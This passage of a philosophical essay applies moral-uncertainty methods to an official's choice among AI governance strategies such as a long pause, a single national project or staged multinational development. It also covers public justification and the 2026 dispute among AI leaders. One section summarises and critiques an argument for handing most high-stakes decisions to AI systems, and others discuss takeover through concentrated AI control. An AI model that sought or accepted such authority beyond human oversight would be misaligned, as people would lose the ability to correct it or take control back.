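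Plant dislikes lotteries for such choices because they ignore how much is at stake under each view. He suggests trades over time. For example, someone could skip meat at dinner, following a view that strongly objects to eating it, and in return follow a more permissive view on a later choice. Similarly, an official could choose a pause now in return for giving flourishing more influence over later decisions, but only if the pause leaves those decisions open.

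## Allowing for choices that cannot be undone

With MEC, the moral parliament or bargaining, the official selects a strategy once, using her present credences and scores. If she selects Staged, she can return to her table in a few years, perhaps with different credences or a criterion she had never considered, but Single project rules this out because one state will already have fixed the values that govern the future. The scores in the process column partly reflect this difference, but only because people may have a claim to revise decisions that affect them. Someone with no credence in process would still have reason to want the chance to decide again, since her other moral views might be mistaken.

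### What it would be worth to know the answer

MacAskill and colleagues define the value of moral information as the expected choiceworthiness of the decision a person would make with the information, minus that of the decision she would make without it. Moral information can be an argument, an experience or anything else that ought to change her credence in a basic moral claim.

Without new information, the official's best choice under MEC is Long pause, which scores 72. If she could first find out for certain which criterion was right, she would choose the strategy that scores 100 on it, so knowing this is worth 28 points. If survival or process were right, she would choose Long pause anyway and gain nothing. If flourishing were right, she would switch to Single project and gain 100 points, and if fairness were right, she would switch to Staged and gain 40. Weighted by credence, these gains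 add up to 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 28.

Waiting for this knowledge is a gamble. Suppose she either learns the right criterion in time to act on it or loses the chance to choose. If losing that chance scores 0, waiting is worthwhile only if the probability of learning in time is above 72%. This threshold falls to 65% if losing the chance results in Race, which totals 20, and rises to 86% if it results in something much worse than any strategy in the table, scoring −100.

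### When study gives an unreliable answer

Nobody will learn for certain which criterion is right, and moral information quickly loses value as it becomes less reliable. MacAskill and colleagues show this with the example of a foundation that has $10 million to spend. Giving the money to a malaria charity would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. Spending it on a campaign against cages would improve the lives of 380 million hens for a year each. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that this improvement has no value, but gives 1% credence to the view that improving one hen's life for a year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If that view is right, the campaign would be 38 times as good as the malaria grant.

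Perfect knowledge would be worth 27% of her budget. If she instead relied on the majority opinion of philosophers, and thought it was right 90% of the time, she should spend up to 18.5% of her budget to learn it. At 75% reliability, she should spend up to 2.9%. At 70%, she should spend nothing, because the malaria grant would still be the better choice even if most philosophers favored helping the hens.

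The same calculation works for the official. Suppose that years of study point to one criterion, which is right with the probability in the first column below. When the study is wrong, it is equally likely to point to any of the other three. She then updates her credences and applies MEC again. The last column shows the lowest probability of keeping the choice at which waiting is worthwhile, if losing the choice scores 0.

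| Reliability of the study | Expected total after it | Value of the study | Required chance of staying free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 28 | 72% |
| 90% | 95.2 | 23.2 | 76% |
| 70% | 85.6 | 13.6 | 84% |
| 40% | 74.4 | 2.4 | 97% |
| 30% | 72 | 0 | Waiting never pays |

Below about 31%, no result would lead her to abandon Long pause, so the study has no value for this decision. These figures are the most she should be willing to give up for the information, which she may be able to get for less. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05% of its output on directly studying what people ought to do. The official could therefore pay for much more moral research without delaying anything.

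### How MEC can advise against learning

The figure of 28 points depends on how she scores the act of learning. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, imagines Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 or give it up for an even chance of a mug worth 96. The gamble is worth 48 on standard expected utility theory and 24 on a risk-averse theory, and she has equal credence in the two. A free oracle that is never wrong offers to tell her which theory is correct. If each theory scores all her options and she averages the results, the gamble gets 36, keeping the sticker gets 32, and asking the oracle gets 31, so MEC ranks asking last.

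The official's table gives the same odd result. Suppose she scores "learn, then choose" on each criterion by averaging over everything she might learn. Its flourishing score, for example, then includes the case where she learns that survival is right and she should choose Long pause. The scores are 83 for survival, 32 for flourishing, 56 for fairness and 74 for process, the same as for the draw among the criteria's favourites. The total is 65.6, so MEC favours choosing Long pause at once, without learning which criterion is right.

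Russell avoids this by scoring an option under each theory only for the case in which that theory is correct. Asking the oracle then gets 40, and learning gets 100 in the official's table. This seems right, because if survival is the correct standard, following it at the expense of flourishing shouldn't count against her. The drawback, which Russell proves, is that someone who always welcomes moral information and thinks risk aversion might be rational must sometimes turn down free information about the facts.

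### Three ways of gaining or losing a second decision

A pause can give people time for moral reflection, but they disagree about how much time that takes. In 2018 MacAskill imagined a "long reflection" in which ten billion people might spend 10,000 years debating what to value. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that some thinkers now take seriously the idea that weeks or months could be enough, because AI would do so much of the work. Torges thinks they conflate forming accurate beliefs, which AI can make much faster, with changing what people value, which still happens at human speed. If Torges is right, a ten-year halt provides time for values to change, which AI cannot provide. If the shorter estimates are right, most of the useful reflection will happen after the halt, so the halt only delays it.

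In either case the halt has to end. Suppose the study is 70% reliable, and whatever she chooses after it determines the whole score. If Long pause has a 50% chance of ending on time and otherwise becomes permanent, it scores 0.5 × 85.6 + 0.5 × 72, or 78.8. If Staged has an 80% chance of remaining open to revision, it scores 0.8 × 85.6 + 0.2 × 68, or about 82. Single project stays at 44 because it allows no second decision. Staged now beats Long pause unless the halt has more than about a 74% chance of ending on time. These probabilities are invented, and a full calculation would also rescore Long pause on flourishing, because the table already lowers that score for the risk of becoming permanent.

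Centralization could protect reflection, since a project without rivals can wait while people think, but it could also let one group end that reflection. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Forethought, November 2026), Torges argues that unconstrained control of powerful enough AI could allow one person or a small group to take over. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a dictator might have no interest in open-ended moral reflection, and that a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right view. They therefore disagree with a surprising number of their early readers, who thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a nearly ideal future by working out what is valuable and then pursuing it. A multinational project whose terms expire carries less risk of such a takeover than Single project, although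 both are forms of centralization.

Permanent safety institutions give up later freedom for security now. In the calculation above, the chance of revising Staged raised its total from 68 to about 82, and making its settlements permanent would forfeit those 14 points. If 100 points of survival again represent a rise in the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, permanence would have to raise that chance by about 3.5 percentage points to offset this, before she counts any loss on process. Some institutions might do so, and a permanent inspectorate that only prevented secret weapons programmes could even protect later choices. A permanent ban on all advanced AI would have to meet a much higher standard, because it would rule out so many of the futures people might come to prefer. In the earlier example, where a pause and permanent institutions were decided together, pausing without permanence scored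 highest even though the scores left out the value of learning.

### What each method implies about a permanent settlement

Under MEC, high stakes can make waiting seem too risky. Suppose the official multiplies the flourishing scores by 5, which makes Single project the winner with 124 points. Waiting for perfect knowledge would be worth 180, so she should wait if the chance of remaining free to choose is above 69%. If she multiplies the scores by 1,000 instead, that chance has to be above 99.7%, because Single project already gets the highest possible flourishing score and any delay puts that at risk. An official who accepts very large multipliers will therefore tend to favour settling the future early, when her moral views have been tested least.

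In a parliament, the result depends on what the delegates expect from further study. If they use the official's credences, they compare Long pause now with the four scores for learning given above. The survival, fairness and process delegates all do better with Long pause, so the parliament votes against learning by 80 to 20. If each delegate instead assumes that honest study would confirm their own view, the flourishing and fairness delegates favour learning. The survival and process delegates are indifferent because they would get Long pause either way, so no delegate has a reason to vote against learning. The official has to stipulate which assumption the delegates use. Delegates who expect her credence in their view to fall also have a motive to push for a permanent settlement while they still have their seats. She could remove that motive by forbidding any parliament to bind later ones.

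Bargaining does not always protect against permanent choices. It excludes Single project if the fallback is Race but keeps it if the fallback is Single project. The Nash product also depends only on the scores, so a permanent version of Staged does as well as a renewable one unless the official has already scored it lower. The official recalculates Lloyd's contracts whenever her credences change, but they are useless once there is nothing left to reallocate.

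### Views that nobody has thought of yet

The illustrative table assigns no credence to moral views that people have yet to discover. MacAskill and colleagues argue that every past generation committed terrible wrongs because of false moral beliefs, and that it would be very surprising if ours were the first to get even the broad outlines right. This is a good reason for the official to reserve some credence for unknown views, but she can't say how they would rank her strategies.

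She can estimate whether people would still be able to act on a better view if they found one. Suppose she scores Staged 80, Long pause 50 and Single project 0 on this, then reserves some credence for unknown views and scales down the rest to make room. Under MEC, Staged overtakes Long pause once the reserve reaches about 12%. The same reserve doesn't change the result of sincere voting in a parliament, where Long pause still beats Staged by about 53 votes to 30. In bargaining, even a tiny reserve would rule out any strategy that left later views no chance, if the fallback also left them none.

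So unknown views deserve modest weight. She has no basis for assigning them enormous stakes, and doing so would bring back every problem with fanaticism in a form that nobody could check. The weight should also depend on how likely people are to recognize a better view and act on it.

### Whether reflection would lead people to agree

All these calculations assume that more time brings better moral views. Forethought gives several reasons to doubt this. People with different values now agree that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. This agreement could disappear once technology allows people to pursue what they value for its own sake. For example, a life designed for the greatest pleasure might contain hardly any preferences, so someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfied preferences would see it as a failure. Moorhouse and MacAskill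 compare this to people who set off from one spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

Past moral progress is weak evidence as well. Most people judge it by modern values, so history naturally seems to have been heading towards them. The trend might have come from industrial economies that rewarded liberal values, and those rewards may end when human labour loses its economic worth. Many past reforms also succeeded because the victims could organize and protest, but animals such as chickens cannot, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

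Moorhouse and MacAskill then argue that agreement is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, most people may find the truth alien, and they might not care about it once they learn it, or might prefer not to learn it. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have no reason to reach the same views. Even two committed hedonists could disagree about which of countless possible experiences are best, and so about how to use nearly all the universe's resources.

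*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* raises the same problem for a single person. If someone could reflect several times from the same starting point and confidently reach different values each time, there may be no fact about what their ideal values are. The official's 100 points depend on there being such a fact. If reflection led her to one of the four criteria at random, with probabilities equal to her present credences, and she followed the result, she would be back at 65.6, which is worse than choosing Long pause today.

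Other things could prevent a good outcome even if people would agree under good conditions. Humanity might die out, competition might shape the future without anyone choosing it, or people might make binding decisions too early. Some ideas might also spread because they are catchy and then become impossible to dislodge. Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in trade between groups with different values than in agreement, although trade also requires many groups to keep some power.

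They still recommend acting as if reflection would lead many people to the same view. They argue that if it wouldn't, one person can achieve little except by gaining power, and even a hundredfold increase would leave that person with a tiny share of the world's power. If people would agree, helping the world survive and reflect does far more good. They make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously. This exception is large here because an official of a leading AI state may be choosing whether to let that state control everything. She needs another reason to refuse, such as fairness, process or doubt about her own values.

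### Handing moral decisions to reflective AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be wiser and more virtuous than people and could keep up with events that move too fast for human deliberation. It adds that advice from AIs would not be enough, because people often ignore moral conclusions they dislike, as when many who become convinced that eating meat is wrong go on eating it.

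The essay, a guest post by a pseudonymous visiting scholar at Forethought, sets conditions for the handover. There should be strong evidence that the systems are aligned, meaning they have no hidden aims. They should be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent over time and far more intelligent than people. They should also have a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. If they find objective moral truths, they should follow them. If there are none, they should act as a moral parliament, giving each view seats in proportion to the share of people who would hold it after ideal reflection.

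Bentham's Bulldog responds to the charge that this would disenfranchise humanity by arguing that most future minds may be digital, and that permanent human control would disenfranchise those minds. People could also keep the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. To prevent a company from building an AI that serves the company's own interests, governments could require the leading models from several developers to agree on a plan. The essay compares keeping people in charge, with AIs as advisers, to letting a novice veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

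The chess comparison assumes what is in dispute, because there is no test of a moral judgement like seeing who won a game. The essay suggests surveying professional philosophers about whether the systems reason better than the best people, but philosophers might favour the systems that agree with them or mistake a persuasive argument for a profound one. The author promises a fuller answer in a later piece and guesses that the odds of success are decent.

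Bentham's Bulldog argues that keeping power in human hands is not obviously safer than giving it to AI systems that might later return it, because people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. But people who keep control can hand it over later if the evidence improves, while those who give it up can recover it only if the AI systems let them. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this, since the essay recommends that any early handover include a legal process for taking power back. Until someone shows that such a process would work against a far more capable system, the official should treat a general handover as irreversible. She could still delegate narrower decisions and study the results.

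### Who would inherit an open future

If the choice is left open, the people who eventually make it may not share the official's concerns. Bentham's Bulldog expects values to drift over long periods towards whichever ones spread most effectively, unless someone fixes them in place or deliberately guides the change. So keeping the choice open neither preserves today's values nor guarantees better ones. It helps only if values change more through argument and experience than through competition, which is a reason to protect free debate and keep power widely distributed during any delay.

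Delay also does irreversible harm. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year from ordinary causes, and no later decision can help them. An official who gives some credence to the person-affecting view has to subtract these losses from the value of what she would learn during a pause.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects more broadly to preventing extinction first and leaving moral philosophy to later generations. If thoughtful altruists who are willing to change their minds end up in control, they will already have averted most of the terrible outcomes. If other people end up in control, they may misuse the options that were kept open. Keeping options open therefore helps least in the cases that matter most to someone who fears a future full of suffering. The post grants that option value still strengthens the case for preventing extinction quite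 a bit, but adds that people may be better placed to reduce the worst risks now than later.

The official can include this in her calculation. Suppose waiting leads either to careful successors who choose after a 70% reliable study, which is worth 85.6 points, or to people who impose something terrible, which is worth −100. Waiting then scores higher than permanently choosing Long pause only if the chance of careful successors is above about 93%. She can improve those odds by making some choices permanent and leaving others open. For example, a treaty could permanently forbid any state or company from using AI to seize control of the others, while keeping every decision about how to use the technology subject to renewal.

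## When the disagreement is between people

So far the official has divided only her own credence among four criteria. But the strategy she chooses will bind billions of people who may divide theirs differently. A company, government or treaty body that uses the same methods has to decide whose credences go into the table.

### Whose credences, and whose list of options

Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, describe three ways to decide which credences to use. One is to address a particular person and use her credences. Another is to use only credences that it would be rational to hold, which allows a wide range but excludes, for example, high confidence in a racist view. The third is to treat a society as a single uncertain person and take the spread of opinion among its members as its credences. Barrett and Schmidt don't choose between these. They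 point out that collective credences require a way to combine people's beliefs and a decision about whose to include, which could be everyone's, every reasonable person's, or only those of the parties to the decision.

This decision can determine the result. The table below uses the scores from the running example with new, invented credences. In the table, the leaders of a national AI project care mostly about flourishing, while the world's population gives more credence to fairness and process.

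| Whose credences | Survival | Flourishing | Fairness | Process | Long pause | Single project | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's leaders | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 38 | 78 | 61 |
| The world's population | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 78 | 28 | 73.5 |
| Half weight to each | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 58 | 53 | 67.25 |

Under MEC, Single project ranks first with the leaders' credences, Long pause with the world's, and Staged if the two groups get equal weight. All three rows use the same forecasts.

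Averaging also hides how sure people are. If 30% of people are certain that survival is the right standard and the rest are certain it isn't, the collective credence in survival is 0.3, just as it would be if everyone were 30% confident in it. People who are unsure might accept a compromise because of their own doubts, but someone who is certain that process is the right standard has no such reason to accept Single project, whatever the average is.

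Whoever lists the options has a similar power. With the official's original credences, Long pause beats Single project by 72 to 44. But if the project's sponsor offers only Race and Single project, arguing that a race will happen otherwise, Single project wins by 44 to 20 under MEC and by 60 votes to 40 in a parliament. A body that represented everyone's credences perfectly could still choose Single project from this shorter list, so the people bound by its decisions also need a way to add options.

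### Public justification

Moral uncertainty theory starts from one person's doubts, while public reason liberalism, a tradition in political philosophy associated with John Rawls and Gerald Gaus, starts from moral disagreement among reasonable people. On this view, a government may use its power only in ways it can justify to every reasonable person. This forbids a government from enforcing laws that some reasonable people reject, but never obliges it to pass a law.

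Barrett and Schmidt ask whether moral uncertainty gives governments a reason to follow this principle. Rawls and Gaus both hinted at a simple argument that it does. If at least one reasonable person is right about each law, a government that enforces only what no reasonable person rejects will never enforce an unjustified law. But it will fail to enforce many laws that it should. The argument also leaves out how serious each kind of mistake is, which is the main fault of My Favourite Option.

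Barrett and Schmidt therefore look for reasons to think that enforcing a rejected law is usually the worse mistake. When reasonable people reject a law, they have a significant chance of being right. Imposing it on them may also be disrespectful or damage social trust, as public reason liberals argue, and no plausible view holds that being justifiable to everyone makes a law worse. Coercion needs special justification on many views, while failing to coerce is not wrong in itself on any plausible view.

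Their last reason depends on how easy the test is to pass. They favour a low bar, under which a law fails only if some reasonable person thinks it is worse than having no law, or at least could not live with it. A law that fails such an easy test is more likely to be a grave wrong. In their example, two reasonable people think having no law would be disastrous. Law 1 is acceptable to both, while Laws 2 and 3 each seem great to one person and disastrous to the other. If a law had to be everyone's first choice, the government could enforce none of them. With a low bar, it could enforce Law 1, which someone with equal credence in the two people's views would probably also choose under MEC.

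The principle runs into trouble when people disagree about whether something matters at all and the stakes are high. Someone who thinks animals have no moral importance may reasonably reject strict limits on meat. But those limits could prevent so much suffering that a government with substantial credence that animals do matter should impose them. Laws that protect foreigners or future generations raise the same problem. Barrett and Schmidt still count the objectors as reasonable, because they think a reasonable person is roughly someone whose view has a significant chance of being right. They conclude that public justification matters a lot, but that very high stakes can override it. It matters more when more people object and when their objections are stronger.

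### A project that its own sponsor favours

Suppose the leaders in the table above prepare to launch Single project because it scores 78 and Staged scores only 61. Other people's objections should first make them less sure of their own views. If they lower their credence in flourishing from 0.6 to below one third and raise their other credences in proportion, Long pause scores higher than Single project.

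Governments also have reason to distrust a calculation that favors acting alone. If ten governments could each launch a project on their own, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one would go ahead is about 65%. Even if every government is careful, the outcome depends on the most confident one. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

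Single project also fails the easy test of public justification. It scores below Race on both fairness and process, so anyone who puts either first has grounds to reject it. If the alternative is Race, only Staged passes, as it did in the bargaining with Race as the fallback.

Most of the people who might object live in other countries. Barrett and Schmidt think foreigners' objections to a law should count, but usually for less than citizens'. Citizens know more about local conditions, have more at stake, and are the ones the law coerces. These reasons carry little weight when one state permanently settles everybody's future. Arguments from political community may still support giving citizens' objections more weight, but they hardly justify ignoring everyone else's.

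The sponsor could reply that the stakes are high enough to override all this, since Barrett and Schmidt give far-future people as an example of such stakes. But if Staged is available, the sponsor has to show what Single project would add. On survival the difference is only 5 points, or half a percentage point if 100 points again represent a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of survival. Most of the case for Single project is its 40-point lead on flourishing, which depends on a disputed ideal and a disputed forecast. The reply is much stronger if other countries refuse to join Staged, because the realistic alternative may then be Race.

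### Process as a column or as a limit

The running example gives process its own column, so high scores elsewhere can make up for a low score there. Single project scores 0 on process and loses under the official's credences, but it still wins under the leaders'. Someone could instead treat process as a rule about who may use the table to make the decision. Under that rule, one state may not launch Single project on its own, whatever the option's total score. The state's leaders could still use the table to work out what to propose, but a body that the affected people could accept as legitimate would have to decide. The rule still allows centralization, because many countries could authorize a joint project by treaty.

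One argument for the column is that legitimacy comes in degrees and no existing institution can represent everyone. If nobody has the right to decide, the default is Race, which also exposes people to danger without their consent. Barrett and Schmidt are closer to this position, since they allow for doubt about the public justification principle itself and let high stakes override it.

However, the column has a serious defect. The leaders give process a credence of 0.05, and that number determines how much everyone else's claim to a say counts. A right to be consulted protects people little if those who want to ignore it can set its weight. Similarly, judges are expected to withdraw from cases in which they have a personal stake, even when they are sure they would rule correctly.

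Someone who accepts MEC can also have reason to adopt a strict rule. Barrett and Schmidt draw an analogy with a utilitarian who thinks torture could be right in some rare emergency but still wants governments never to use it, because they would be far more likely to torture wrongly than to face a real exception. Leaders who believe they have found the one case for acting alone could be wrong in the same way, and nobody could correct them after a permanent settlement. The rule is therefore more persuasive when applied to Single project than to a policy that later governments can repeal. To avoid favouring Race by default, the rule should also apply to companies whose continued development puts everyone at risk.

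### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued about whether people or AI should make decisions. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to the report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. The report also quotes Amodei as saying that there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions.

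Rival executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang of Meta as writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

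Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his reply, described in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

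If Mills describes the reasoning correctly, it treats human control as one consideration among several, which good enough results can outweigh. Amodei replied that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, so he treats legitimacy as a limit. Someone could hold both positions by weighing results against control for particular tasks and applying Amodei's limit to government.

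On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They said society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but, as Constantin notes, they did not say who would check that companies obeyed the limits. The journalist Garrison Lovely applies the demand for consent to building the technology at all, objecting in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that nobody voted for the race to build AGI.

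### Imagined bargains and real ones

A government can't meet the process standard by running a moral parliament with delegates for everyone's views, because imagining people's views cannot replace asking them. The imagined delegates know only what the official knows, so they can't raise an objection that hasn't occurred to her. Countries left out of Staged have not consented to it, even though she gave fairness 20 votes. An imagined parliament is more useful for finding proposals to put to real parliaments.

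Real negotiators can speak for themselves, but their influence depends on their power, however plausible their moral views are. Fairness has a fifth of the delegates in the official's parliament, but a poor country with no chips or AI companies might have almost nothing to offer in treaty talks.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that groups with different values could still gain a lot from trade. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. On a much larger scale, people who want a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians settled the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly the best future by its own standards. Groups can also trade because they care about different times or tolerate different risks, or they can use the same resources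 to serve both their aims. For example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom could build a society with plenty of both.

These gains depend on several conditions. The parties have to trust each other to keep their promises, and superintelligent AI might make this easier by enforcing contracts. Power has to remain spread among many groups. Single project would leave one state with nearly all the bargaining power, whereas Staged would keep several parties with something to offer. Majorities must not ban things that they care little about but minorities value highly. The groups also have to want sufficiently different things. Two groups that each want as many resources as possible for their own precise purpose have little to trade, and people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods may gain less from trading with each other than with an environmentalist.

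Threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. If she carries out the threat, she can do a lot of harm with few resources. On a view where one unit of resources used for harm cancels the good done with 100 units, using 1% of all resources to carry out such threats would more than cancel the good done with the other 99%.

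Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires large sacrifices. If groups spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying them out, trade is likely to produce a mostly great future only on views where value has an upper limit, harms don't weigh much more than benefits, and harms are simply subtracted from benefits before the limit applies. Without such threats, the outlook is good on every kind of view considered except those on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. It is not obvious that all the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented this, or that the system would last. Forethought has not studied the problem in depth and notes that researchers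 hesitate to publish on it, because knowing about such threats can make people more likely to use them.

A state able to launch Single project alone could threaten to do so, telling other countries to join on its terms or have no say at all. Single project would then be the fallback if negotiations failed, and the other countries could expect only what that state was willing to give them. They would have a much stronger position if they agreed on inspections and a ban on unilateral launches before any state was close to being able to launch alone.
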